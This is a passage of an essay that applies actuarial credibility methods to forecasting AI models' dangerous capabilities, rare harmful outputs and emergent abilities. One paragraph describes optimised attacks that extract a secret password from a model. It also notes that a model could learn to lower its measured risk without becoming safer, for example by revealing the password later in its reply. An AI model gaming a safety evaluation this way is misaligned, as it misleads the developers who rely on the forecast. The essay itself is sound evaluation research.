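as shown in the textbook chapter *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, which Dean first drafted. The beta distribution with the same mean and variance as the five families has α = 2.85 and β = 6.65, which add up to K. So the class average has the same effect as 9.5 extra tasks, of which the model solved 2.85. After 12 successes in 20 tasks, the estimate is 14.85/29.5, or 50.3% again.

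The answer depends on the prior. Suppose the developer instead believed that the new model's rate had to equal one of the five families' rates, each equally likely. The posterior mean after 12 successes would then be 47.3%, because this prior rules out any rate above 50%.

Statisticians call the pull towards the class average "shrinkage". In an example from *Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, three groups average 12, 13 and 8, and the overall average is 11. With a weight (Z) of 0.74 on each group's own average, the estimates become 11.7, 12.5 and 8.8. The highest group moves down and the lowest moves up because extreme results are more likely than others to be partly due to luck.

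Bühlmann did not think a small squared error was enough to justify using the posterior mean, so he added the fairness argument that customers with the same record should together pay for their own claims. For AI models, this means that if many models each solved 12 of 20 tasks, their true success rates should average about 50.3%.

However, some of those models would be well above the average. With the beta prior, there is about a one in seven chance that the new model's true success rate is above 60%. Squared error penalizes an estimate ten points too low the same as one ten points too high. A developer more worried about missing a dangerous capability could base its decision on the upper part of the posterior distribution instead of the mean.

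### Families with unequal records

Bühlmann's original model gives each member the same exposure in every period, but a company may insure 50 vehicles one year and 80 the next. In 1970 he and Erwin Straub published a version for unequal exposure. They assumed that the variance of a member's average result is inversely proportional to the exposure behind it, so that doubling the number of vehicles halves the variance. The formula becomes

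Z = m / (m + K)

where m is the member's total exposure, such as vehicle-years, and K is still W/B, with W now measured per unit of exposure. In an example from Dean, a health insurer has a K of 500 and an average annual cost of $2,400 per person. One employer with 240 insured people had costs of $3,000 per person. Its Z is 240/740, or 0.32, and the estimate is $2,595.

For AI models, the natural unit of exposure is a separate task. Ten attempts at the same task mainly show how reliably the model solves that task, so they do not count as ten units. A developer that counted every attempt as a unit would make Z too large.

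When some families have been tested on more tasks than others, an evaluator must also decide how much each family counts toward the class average. *The Use of Collateral Data in Credibility Theory* (Jewell, 1975) explains that Bühlmann and Straub replaced the known average with an average of the members' records, each weighted by its own Z. With a K of 9.5, a family tested on 100 tasks has a Z of 0.91 and a family tested on 5 has a Z of 0.34. The first family counts 2.6 times as much as the second, although it attempted 20 times as many tasks, because further tasks make one family's rate more precise but provide no information about how other families perform.

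### Checkpoints within families

A checkpoint of the target model belongs to a model family, and the family belongs to the class of all models. The developer could use the average of either group, or combine the two averages using hierarchical credibility.

Jewell developed the method for insurance contracts within a company's portfolio, which is one of many portfolios. In the simpler theory, the portfolio's average is already known, so the records of other contracts don't affect the estimate for a given contract. Jewell noted that many analysts found this disturbing. In his model, the insurer first estimates the portfolio's average from its contracts and the nationwide average, then uses the result as the class average for each contract. Taylor (1979), in *Credibility analysis of a general hierarchical model*, showed that longer hierarchies also reduce to a sequence of ordinary credibility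 calculations.

Car insurance is a close parallel to AI models. Ohlsson (2006), in *Credibility estimators in multiplicative models*, used Swedish data on about 2,500 car models, most of which had too few claims to rate on their own. Cars of the same brand shared some risk characteristics, so an insurer can use a well-known brand's record to rate a new model that has no claims yet.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that models solve 30% of tasks on average. The variance is 0.02 between families, 0.01 between checkpoints of one family and 0.18 between the results of one checkpoint. Three checkpoints from one family were each tested on 20 tasks and solved 35%, 40% and 45% of them, and the developer wants an estimate for a fourth.

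Before the fourth checkpoint attempts any tasks, the best estimate for it is the family's average. The average of the first three checkpoints estimates the family's true average with an error variance of (0.01 + 0.18/20)/3, or 0.0063. The three checkpoints' average of 40% therefore gets a weight of 0.02/(0.02 + 0.0063), or 0.76, and the class average of 30% gets the remaining 0.24. The estimate is 0.76 × 40% + 0.24 × 30%, or 37.6%.

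The fourth checkpoint then solves 12 of 20 tasks, and the developer updates both levels.

1. The four checkpoints now average 45%. With four of them the family's weight rises to 0.81, and the estimate of its average becomes 42.1%.
2. For a single checkpoint, K is 0.18/0.01, or 18, so Z is 20/38, or 0.53. The estimate for the fourth checkpoint is 0.53 × 60% + 0.47 × 42.1%, or 51.5%.

Jewell pointed out that the family's weight would not reach 1 even if each checkpoint attempted an unlimited number of tasks. In this example it would stop at 0.89, because the four checkpoints might not be typical of the family. The developer would need more checkpoints to raise that limit.

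### What the five-family example assumes

The example treats the families' success rates as known, but in practice the developer has to estimate them, and some of the observed differences will be due to chance. Suppose the rates of 10% to 50% came from tests of only 20 tasks per family. The usual sample formulas give a variance of 0.025 between the observed rates and a W of 0.20. Chance accounts for W/20, or 0.01, of that variance, which leaves 0.015 for B. K rises to 13.3 and Z falls to 0.60, so the estimate for the new model that solved 12 of 20 tasks is now 48%, just below the developer's level for strengthening security. If the same observed rates came from only ten tasks per family, Z would be 0.27 and the estimate 38%.

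With short records, the estimate of B can be negative. Dean gives an example with two policyholders, one with 0, 3 and 0 claims in three years and the other with 2, 1 and 2, for which the formula gives a B of −1/3. Dean would replace it with zero, which makes Z zero and gives both policyholders the class average. *Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* instead concludes that the method doesn't work in such a case. That conclusion is safer for dangerous capabilities. If Z were set to zero, the developer would ignore the new model's results because the tests of older families had been too short to tell them apart.

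The example also assumes that the results on the 20 tasks are independent, given the model's true success rate. Suppose the tasks come in four groups of five, and a model that solves one task in a group always solves the other four. The 20 results then provide only as much information as four independent results. Z falls to 4/13.5, or 0.30, and a model that solved 60% of the tasks would get an estimate of 39%. The 20 tasks also have to be a fair sample of the suite used to measure the families' success rates. If the developer ran the easiest tasks first, the new model's measured success rate would be too high.

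Finally, the example assumes that the families are exchangeable, meaning that before seeing any results, the developer has no reason to expect any of them to do better or worse than the rest. This is plausible for six families of similar size and date, but not if the new model has ten times the compute of the others or is a later checkpoint in a run where scores have been rising. Bühlmann's formula also requires each member's true rate to stay constant over time, and he suggested that actuaries study trends as well.

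If the developer ignores this and has no results yet, the formula gives 30% for a model that everyone expects to beat the best earlier family, which solved 50%. The new model's own results usually correct such an error, but only if the earlier families differed. If all five had a success rate of 1%, B and Z would both be zero, and the estimate would stay at 1% even if the new model solved all 20 tasks. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on AISI's Zero Energy range was close to this case.

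## What if the new model lies outside the range of the earlier ones?

Developers usually train a larger model because they expect it to beat every earlier one. This breaks the exchangeability assumption behind Bühlmann's formula, so averaging the larger model with its predecessors makes the estimate too low.

### How large the error is

Take the five families with success rates of 10% to 50%, and suppose that each used ten times the training compute of the one before. The target uses ten times the compute of the fifth, and its true success rate is 60%, as the trend suggests. On average it solves 12 of 20 tasks, which the formula turns into an estimate of 50.3%. The expected error is

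(1 − Z) × (true rate − class average)

or 0.32 × 30, which is about 10 percentage points. It is 20 points after five tasks and just under 3 after a hundred. After ten tasks, a typical result of six solved gives an estimate of 45.4%, so a developer that strengthens security at 50% would wait when it should act.

The trend predicts a score as high as 60% here, so the usual reason for pulling such a result towards the average, that it is surprisingly high, doesn't apply. The errors also don't cancel out. An insurer that shrinks every customer's record towards the average will charge some too much and others too little, but a developer that does this only when forecasting its newest and largest model will be too low nearly every time.

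### Shrinking the trend instead of the level

Actuaries faced this problem in the early 1970s, when inflation was raising the cost of car accident injuries. *Credibility for Regression Models with Application to Trend* (Hachemeister, 1975) used the average claim in five US states for each of 12 quarters. In the first state, the average claim rose from $1,738 to $2,517. A three-year average would be out of date, but a small state had too few claims for a reliable trend of its own.

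Hachemeister solved this by fitting a straight line to each state's claims and applying credibility weights to the line's slope and intercept. The estimated trend for a state with few claims then depends partly on data from the rest of the country. Weighting the trend can change a forecast considerably. *Credibility theory features of actuar*, by Dutang, Goulet and colleagues, documents a software package for such calculations. In its example, a method that shrinks only levels gives the first state an estimate of $2,048, while shrinking the trend gives $2,457 for the next quarter.

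The original version had a flaw that Hachemeister called distressing. In the fourth state, claims were rising by $27.81 a quarter, compared with $43.35 countrywide, but the combined estimate was $10.85, lower than both. Bühlmann and Gisler (1997), in *Credibility in the Regression Case Revisited*, traced such results to the intercept, the line's height at time zero, which is outside the data. An error in the slope also causes an error in the height there, and the formula mixes the two.

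Their remedy was to measure the height at the centre of the data. If height and slope then vary independently across the class, each gets its own ordinary credibility factor:

Z for the height = V / (V + σ²/τ₀²)

Z for the slope = VT / (VT + σ²/τ₁²)

V is the number of observations (or their total weight), T is the variance of the times they were made, and σ² is the variance of single results around the line. τ₀² and τ₁² are the variances of heights and slopes across the class. In one of Bühlmann and Gisler's examples, a member has a slope of 7 and its class has a slope of 10. The old method estimates the member's slope as 3.7, and the new one estimates it as 8.8.

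For AI models, compute can take the place of time. In the developer's own family, the three small models used a thousandth, a hundredth and a tenth of the target's compute and solved 6, 12 and 24 tasks. The best-fitting straight line through these scores is at 14 tasks for the middle model and rises by 9 tasks with each tenfold increase in compute. Suppose other families average 20 tasks at that point and gain 15 per tenfold increase, and that σ² is 16, τ₀² is 48 and τ₁² is 8 (all invented).

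1. V is 3, so Z for the height is 3/(3 + 16/48), or 0.9. The height becomes 0.9 × 14 + 0.1 × 20, or 14.6.
2. The models sit at −1, 0 and 1 on the compute scale, so T is 2/3. Z for the slope is 2/(2 + 16/8), or 0.5, and the slope becomes 12.
3. The target is two tenfold steps above the middle model, so the estimate is 14.6 + 2 × 12, or about 39 tasks.

The family's own line would give 32 solved tasks, and the other families' line would give 50. Shrinking only the level would give 14.6, which is fewer than the 24 tasks that the largest of the small models solved.

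Forecasts get worse further out because the slope's error is multiplied by the distance. In this example, the line's typical error is 4.6 tasks at the target and 10.2 tasks three tenfold steps beyond it. The developer can reduce the error by spreading its small models over a wider range of compute. If the models were a hundredfold apart instead of tenfold, T would be four times as large and Z for the slope would rise to 0.8.

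These error figures assume that the true relationship is a straight line. The small models' scores double from each model to the next, and a line fitted to the logarithms of the family's own scores would predict 48, compared with 32 for a line fitted to the scores themselves. Bühlmann and Gisler leave open whether to use a straight line, a quadratic or something more complicated. Choosing a scaling law, the formula that relates scores to compute, is therefore a separate problem, and credibility weights cannot correct a wrong choice.

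The method still assumes exchangeability, but of slopes and heights instead of scores. This assumption is easier to believe, since a developer may not know whether its new family will gain more or less from extra compute than other families did. It stops being believable if the developer chose the new family's training method because that method makes better use of compute.

### Giving more weight to similar cases

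Another repair is to give the most weight to the members of the class that resemble the target. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, tries this for Waymo, which runs driverless taxis. An insurer must price coverage when Waymo enters a city where it has no record, and the streets there may be quite different from those in the cities it already serves.

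The data cover 648 crashes over about 116 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin between June 2025 and April 2026. They include crashes that were not Waymo's fault, so the rates are roughly ten times those of liability claims. Phoenix had 2.9 crashes per million miles and Austin had 10.2. The ordinary credibility factor, which is the weight given to a city's own record, ranges from 0.12 for Austin, with 7 million miles, to 0.46 for Phoenix, with 47 million.

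Jang measured similarity by training a small neural network on road layouts, population, land use and human drivers' crashes in 5,239 small areas of seven cities. The network places each city at a point in an abstract space, and two cities have a similarity near 1 if their points are close and near 0 if the points are far apart. Boston's similarity to San Francisco is 0.87, and Denver's to Austin is 0.76.

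The next step predicts how far a new city's crash rate will deviate from what its measured features, such as its share of main roads, would suggest. Jang assumes that the cities' deviations (on a logarithmic scale) follow a joint normal distribution in which similar cities tend to deviate together. Given the known cities' deviations, the expected deviation of the new city is

sᵀS⁻¹d

where d lists the known deviations, s lists the new city's similarities to the known cities, and S is the table of similarities among the known cities. With one known city, this is just its deviation times the similarity, so 87% of San Francisco's deviation would carry over to Boston. With several, the S⁻¹ stops near-duplicates from counting twice. If the target has a similarity of 0.6 to each of two known cases, and those two have a similarity of 0.9 to each other, they get weights of 0.32 each, which together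 is hardly more than the 0.6 that one would get alone. If their similarity to each other is only 0.2, they get 0.5 each.

Jang tested several models by leaving out each city in turn and predicting its crashes from the other three. Each model's score is its log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual result, so higher is better. A model with a single rate for all cities scored −133. Models with partial pooling, which lets cities have different rates but pulls those rates toward a common average, scored between −28 and −30.

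Most of that gap comes from Phoenix. It had 134 crashes, but the other three cities' combined rate implies about 345, and a model with a single rate assigns almost no probability to counts far outside 345 ± 19. The partial-pooling models were also fitted without Phoenix's crashes, but they allowed for differences between cities and so gave a much wider range. This suggests that their main advantage was a range that better reflected the uncertainty, which a developer could also achieve by reporting how much earlier families differed.

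The learned similarity measure did not help, scoring −30.2 compared with −28.2 for the model that treated cities as exchangeable apart from their measured features. Jang argues that four cities are too few to tell, and supports this with simulations in which the learned measure is correct by construction. Even then, a single test would have to include about twelve cities to have an 80% chance of favouring the learned measure over a simpler distance measure. More crashes per city would not solve the problem. The simulations show why the test could have missed a real advantage, but they are not evidence that one exists.

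### What carries over from cities to AI models

A developer with five earlier model families has about as little evidence for a similarity measure as Jang had with so few cities, however many tasks each family has attempted. The discount for near-duplicates is also useful here, since several sizes of one model family are closer to one case than to several.

Changes in the system may matter more than changes in its surroundings. Jang estimates that Waymo's crash rates typically differ by a factor of about 2.8 between software versions and about 1.5 between cities. The comparison is weak because one version accounts for about 99% of the crashes, leaving only a handful for the other two.

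Leaving out one factor can greatly distort a forecast. The median forecasts for new cities are 0.7 crashes per million miles for Miami, 1.0 for Denver and 1.2 for Boston, all far below the 2.9 of the safest city in the data. The likely reason is that the formula for new cities omits the effect of the software version, which multiplies the rate by about 6 for the version in general use. Including it would give roughly 4, 6 and 7, in line with the existing cities. A developer would make a similar mistake if it carried over the effect of compute from earlier models but left out the effect of post-training.

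The assumption that a new case lies among the old ones does not carry over. Boston is within the range of other cities, but a new model may be outside the range of earlier models. When a target resembles none of the known cases, all its similarities are close to zero, so the expected deviation is too, and the estimate falls back to the average. Similarity weighting by itself therefore brings back the error it was meant to correct. Suppose the best earlier model solved 20 tasks more than average and the target's similarity to it is 0.5. Using that model alone, the formula predicts that the target will beat the average by only 10 tasks, and so do worse than the earlier model.

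A developer can avoid this by applying the weights to deviations from a trend. In the example above, the trend gave about 39 tasks. If the most similar earlier model had exceeded the trend's estimate for it by 6 tasks, a similarity of 0.5 would add 3 to the new model's estimate. The developer would still need a way to measure similarity. Jang could use data on human drivers' crashes, which exist for every city. Public benchmark scores might serve the same purpose for AI models, if models with similar scores also have similar dangerous capabilities.

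### What zero failures in testing can rule out

A forecast can also go beyond the range of the data even when the model stays the same. Developers test a model on thousands of queries, but users may then send it billions. Some harmful behaviour may be too rare to appear in the tests.

Suppose a model gives no harmful answer to n independent test queries. If the true rate of harmful answers is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the tests leave plausible at 95% confidence:

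1. Taking logarithms, n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3.
2. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p.
3. So p is about 3/n.

By the rule of three, if an event hasn't occurred in n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence bound on its rate is about 3/n. After 1,000 queries without a harmful answer, the rate of harmful answers could still be 0.3%, or 3,000 per million queries. Ruling out a rate above one in a million at the same confidence level takes about three million queries without a harmful answer.

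By the same rule, a short benchmark can establish little, since a model that fails all 41 tasks on ExploitBench could still have a success rate of about 7% on tasks of that kind. This upper limit applies only to the model that took the test. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the Zero Energy range limit how high Sol's success rate there could be, but they don't limit GPT-6 Astra's.

### Forecasting from near misses

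The rule of three uses only the fact that no test produced a harmful answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gets more information from the same tests by measuring how close each query came to producing one. A language model's output is partly random, so a query that it refuses nearly every time may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. The method has four steps.

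1. For each test query, estimate the probability p of a harmful answer, either from the probabilities the model assigns to the words of one such answer or by sampling many answers.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating them to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
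4. Extend the line to rarer queries. The score that one query in 100,000 exceeds is the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries.

The straight line is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. Many distributions have nearly the same shape at the far end of the tail. If the line is straight, −ln p is divided by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is 1.5 and the developer has tested 1,000 queries.

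| Number of queries | −ln p for the riskiest | Chance that it produces a harmful answer | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 9.0 | 0.01% | Measured |
| 1,000 | 6.0 | 0.25% | Measured |
| 10,000 | 4.0 | 1.8% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 2.7 | 6.9% | Forecast |

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors* compares extrapolation to measuring a lake's temperature at several shallow depths and using the pattern to work out how cold it is further down.

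Jones and colleagues tried the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the riskiest of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the sizes and models they tried, 72% were that close. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten.

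They also found that the overall risk can be high even when no single query is very risky. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 63%.

The largest test covered a thousandfold increase in queries. Going from thousands of test queries to billions of real ones is about a millionfold increase, and Jones and colleagues did not check the method at that scale because of the cost. They also drew the test queries and the later queries from the same source. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) points out that the method needs access to the distribution of queries after release. Attackers who adapt to the model will change that distribution.

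### When the riskiest queries are of a different kind

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the same forecasts on real user prompts marked as toxic. It measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word, using eleven openly available models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. For every model, the forecast was too low at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast did worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast.

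Those figures show the method in an unfavourable light, because they come from the model size with the worst error and each forecast used only 44 prompts, while Jones and colleagues used at least 100. But the errors were all underestimates, which is the dangerous direction, and they did not change steadily with model size. Among the Gemma models, the factor was 55 for the smallest, 5 for the next and 246 for the largest. If a developer used the error measured on a small model to correct the forecast for a large one, the corrected forecast could still be far too low.

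One explanation is that the test set may lack the riskiest kind of prompt. Schwarzer and Niekum built an example in which a model has to keep a password secret and 0.32% of prompts are specially optimised attacks. A random set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing no attacks, while a set of 891 has about a 94% chance of containing at least one. If the set contains none, the fitted line describes only ordinary prompts, and the attacks lie far above it. This is another reference class problem, because the tested prompts are the wrong class for predicting the worst ones. Drawing the line differently would not help if ordinary prompts carry no information about the attacks.

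Developers can't simply add a safety margin to every forecast, because a margin large enough for the offensive-word forecasts would make some others less accurate. On several other measures, including the length of replies and a rating of their toxicity, Schwarzer and Niekum found that the forecasts were already too high on average. They think these scores have a ceiling, and the line continues past it.

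They propose changing the model itself, by fine-tuning it to make the forecast accurate. In the password game, this reduced the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version of the training reduced the error on toxic prompts about threefold. The largest model they trained had 8 billion weights, far fewer than a frontier model. They also warn that a model could learn to lower its measured risk without becoming safer, for example by revealing the password later in its reply, so developers should check it with tests not used in the training.

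### Does AI change too fast for actuarial methods?

Insurers can usually assume that next year's drivers will be much like this year's. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a plan by Trout, Koyejo and colleagues for insuring AI agents, argues that risk models based on past losses will always lag behind frontier AI. It estimates that the length of task agents can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate it grows eightfold in a year, so a class average based on last year's models is a poor guide to this year's.

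The credibility formula partly adjusts for this, because Z rises when successive generations differ more. In the five-family example, doubling the variance between families raises Z after 20 tasks from 0.68 to 0.81. But the adjustment doesn't help before the target has any results, because the whole estimate then comes from the class or its trend.

Trout and colleagues answer their own objection by proposing that insurers use performance tests in place of the usual tables of past losses. These tests measure how often the current system fails in simulated conditions, so they do not go out of date as those tables do. Trout and colleagues cite nuclear power as a precedent for working with little data, since insurers' prices there were remarkably accurate by the 1970s. The precedent is not very close, because they estimate that developing a nuclear plant and learning from its operation takes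 about 50 years, compared with about eight months for AI agents.

If the target model does not exist yet, the developer must still extrapolate from tests on smaller models or checkpoints. The reply is also weakest for the most dangerous capabilities. Trout and colleagues expect ordinary private insurers to offer almost no cover for AI catastrophes costing more than $50 billion, such as AI-enabled bioterrorism, because the losses would be too large and hit too many customers at once.

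## Do abilities appear suddenly as models grow?

A developer can extrapolate from small models only if their scores indicate something about how the target model will perform. Scores of 6, 12 and 24 solved tasks suggest a trend to extend, but if the scores are 0, 0 and 0, the target might solve none of the tasks or half of them. Researchers have argued since 2022 about how often large models gain abilities that smaller ones show no trace of, and why.

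### Tasks that only the largest models could do

Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They concluded that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. In their graphs, the score stays near the level of random guessing until training compute passes some critical amount, then rises well above that level.

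Their examples came from published tests of several model families. In arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training used 2 × 10^22 operations, and Google's LaMDA models until it used 10^23. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, models trained with about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while those trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 did much better. A fuller list had 137 abilities, according to the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025).

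The Word in Context test, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, shows how chance-level scores can mislead about what larger models will be able to do. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models, trained with up to about 5 × 10^23 operations, did no better than chance. GPT-3's developers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested trying another one. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that change, using about five times as much compute.

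The amount of compute at which abilities appeared also varied between model families. On 14 tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion weights beat chance, while LaMDA and GPT-3 models with more than twice as many weights did not. Wei and colleagues thought better training data might be one reason. A forecaster who used all models with similar compute as the reference class would have wrongly expected that PaLM model to fail.

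### How steady improvement can look like a jump

If a cyberattack has 20 steps that must all succeed, and a model completes each step independently with probability r, the model completes the attack with probability r^20.

| Reliability per step | Average number of failed steps | Attacks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 8 | 0.004% |
| 80% | 4 | 1% |
| 90% | 2 | 12% |
| 95% | 1 | 36% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 82% |

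Suppose the first four rows describe four models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The number of failed steps halves each time, which is steady progress. But if they were tested on 100 such attacks and only complete successes counted, the models would score about 0, 1, 12 and 36. A developer who had trained only the first two might conclude that the family could not carry out such attacks.

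A sudden change can be discontinuous, unpredictable or both. It is discontinuous if the score jumps with no values in between, however closely the developer spaces the models. It is unpredictable if a forecaster could not have foreseen it from the smaller models. The completion rate in the table rises steeply, but the rise is neither discontinuous nor unpredictable. A forecaster who had counted failed steps could have assumed the halving would continue and predicted 12% and 36% for the next two models. Predictability matters more than continuity for safety, because a developer can prepare for a jump it expects.

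### Jumps that disappeared under another measure

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that many reported jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. In the paper's simplified model, the loss (a measure of the model's error in predicting text) falls smoothly as the model grows, so the probability p of getting one token right, exp(−loss), rises smoothly. If an answer has L tokens and all must be correct, accuracy is roughly p^L, as in the 20-step attack. The average number of wrong tokens, L(1 − p), falls steadily instead.

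They also blamed small test sets. A test with n questions cannot produce a score between zero and 1/n. In the example, a model that completes 80% of the steps has a true success rate of 1% on whole tasks. On a 41-task suite, it would fail every task 62% of the time, and the developer would see a score of zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation in three ways. They first had four GPT-3 models multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit numbers. Accuracy on the longer answers jumped at the largest size. When they scored the same answers by the number of token changes needed to correct them, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy turned out to be above chance.

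They then looked at BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Two of its 39 preferred metrics accounted for over 92% of the jumps that researchers had identified by hand. One metric gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. For LaMDA, jumps under the second metric disappeared under the Brier score, which gives partial credit for the probability on the right option.

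Finally, they created jumps on purpose in image models, where nobody had reported any. The average error of networks that compress and reconstruct photographs fell steadily as the networks grew. Counting only the photographs with an error below a chosen cutoff made the ability seem to appear suddenly. Networks that classify handwritten characters showed a similar jump when they got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly.

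The image experiments show that a harsh metric can produce a jump, but the arithmetic results are better evidence about language models because they come from scoring the same answers differently. Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that the mirage existed only because of the choice of metric. The paper's claim is weaker and leaves open the possibility that some abilities may really appear abruptly.

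Wei and colleagues had already noticed part of this. On six BIG-bench tasks, the models' loss on the correct answers fell while their scores were still flat. But they could not tell from this at what model size the scores would start to rise.

An average over steps can also hide a bottleneck. Suppose a model completes each of 19 steps with 99% reliability and a 20th with 5%. Its average reliability is 94%, from which the formula would predict a completion rate of 31%, but the true rate is 4%. If a larger model raises the weak step to 90%, the completion rate jumps to 74% while average reliability rises only to 99%. To predict this jump, the developer would have to know in advance which step was the hard one and track it separately.

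### A threshold that smoother scoring did not remove

In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) found jumps that the metric argument does not explain. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion weights, on the same mixture of text and compared them by pre-training loss instead of size. This loss is the average of −ln(p) over the training text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A loss of 2.2 corresponds to a typical probability of about 11%.

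On eight of the twelve datasets, scores rose steadily from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2 and then began to climb. Models with the same loss had about the same scores, whatever their size.

When Du and colleagues rescored the exam questions using smoother measures, the probability of the right answer also stayed at chance until the threshold. The Brier score improved earlier, but it can improve without a model getting better at identifying the right answer. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options, giving one of them 70% and the others 10% each. It is right a quarter of the time, and its Brier score, added up over the four options, averages 1.02 (lower is better). If it learns to give every option 25%, the score improves to 0.75, although the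 model is no better at identifying the right answer. The smooth Brier curves that Schaeffer and colleagues found for LaMDA may partly reflect this kind of improvement.

Scores climb gradually after the threshold, so these curves bend rather than jump. A forecaster whose models all have losses above 2.2 still can't predict the bend, because the flat part of the curve gives no sign of where it ends.

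Once some model has crossed the threshold, the forecaster can use that threshold to make predictions about later models. Suppose the loss approaches a floor of 1.7, and each tenfold increase in compute removes a quarter of the remaining distance. Three small models have losses of 2.60, 2.38 and 2.21, and all score 25% on a four-option exam. The target, with ten times the compute of the third, should have a loss of 2.08. A forecaster who looks only at the scores would predict 25% again, but one who knows the threshold from an earlier model family would expect a higher score.

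This suggests a reference class of models with the same loss, regardless of size. That class is hard to use across companies because losses depend on the training text and on how each developer divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues suggest comparing models on a shared public text. They also warn that larger models may not reach any further thresholds, so the threshold at 2.2 is weak evidence about abilities that no model has shown yet.

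### Which measure matters for harm?

An attacker who must complete all 20 steps of an attack gains little from completing 19. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, argues that for AI abilities in general, people usually care about success on the whole task, and that it is unclear whether a smoother measure can predict it. On this view, the all-or-nothing metric is the right one, and the jump it shows is real for anyone defending against the attack.

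The per-step success rate, which changes more smoothly than the completion rate, is more relevant when a person helps the model. A model that is 80% reliable per step completes a 20-step attack 1% of the time on its own, but 21% of the time if a skilled attacker can repair up to two failed steps. A test suite that counts only unaided successes would miss most of this risk. Developers therefore have a reason to record both rates, even if only the completion rate appears in their safety policy.

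DeepMind's other objection is that researchers often find the smooth measure only after seeing which ability jumped. A forecaster has to choose from many smooth measures beforehand. Some of them might level off while the ability keeps improving, or improve without the ability ever appearing. Schaeffer and colleagues showed that a smooth curve could have described the arithmetic results, but they didn't show that someone would have picked that curve when only the small models existed.

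The same objection applies to the jump from GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to GPT-6 Astra's successes on AISI's Zero Energy range. If the range consisted of 20 independent steps, raising the success rate on each step from 80% to 99% would raise the success rate on the whole range from 1% to 82%. The jump is therefore compatible with gradual progress on each step, although it surprised AISI.

### Differences between training runs

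Most scaling graphs show one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) asked what would happen if developers trained the same model many times with different seeds. The seed is a number that determines the model's random starting weights and the order of its training data.

Zhao and colleagues trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly could not. The share of successful runs rose gradually as the models grew. With only one run per size, however, some seeds produced a smooth curve and others a sudden jump. The two groups were still visible under a continuous measure of error, so harsh scoring did not cause the split.

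Zhao and colleagues found something similar with a small language model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. To avoid the cost of training it from scratch 80 times, they randomised part of its final layers and continued training on data that included MMLU exam questions. When these questions made up 10% of the data, some runs scored near zero because they never learned to answer in the multiple-choice format, while others scored 25% or more. A model three times larger learned the format in every run. This is indirect evidence about frontier models, since the experiment used partial retraining and tested an ability as simple as following a format.

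A third explanation is that each training run either gains the ability or doesn't, so the jump is real, but the probability of gaining it can change smoothly with model size. Suppose this probability is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four sizes, and a run solves about 40 of 100 tasks if it gains the ability and none if it doesn't. A developer who trains one model of each size has a 63% chance that the two smallest will both score zero. At the largest size, the average score over many runs would be 36, but the developer's single run will score either zero or about 40. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 10% of runs at some size gain the ability, the developer would need about 30 runs at that size, all scoring zero.

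Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside the models in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*. They used ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and tested simple abilities such as continuing a repeated sequence. Some of the smallest models never learned to do this, but all the 160- and 410-million-weight models did. The timing varied randomly between runs, but larger models learned earlier on average.

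The probability of the correct next token stayed very low and then shot up between two neighbouring checkpoints, less than 1% of the training run apart. At the same moment, the model learned new attention patterns, which determine the earlier words it uses to predict the next one. Baherwani and colleagues copied these patterns from just after the jump into the checkpoint just before it, and this recovered most of the missing ability. The experiment makes a strong case that learning the patterns caused the jump, though only for simple abilities in very small models. (Whether developers can detect such changes before the ability appears is a separate question.)

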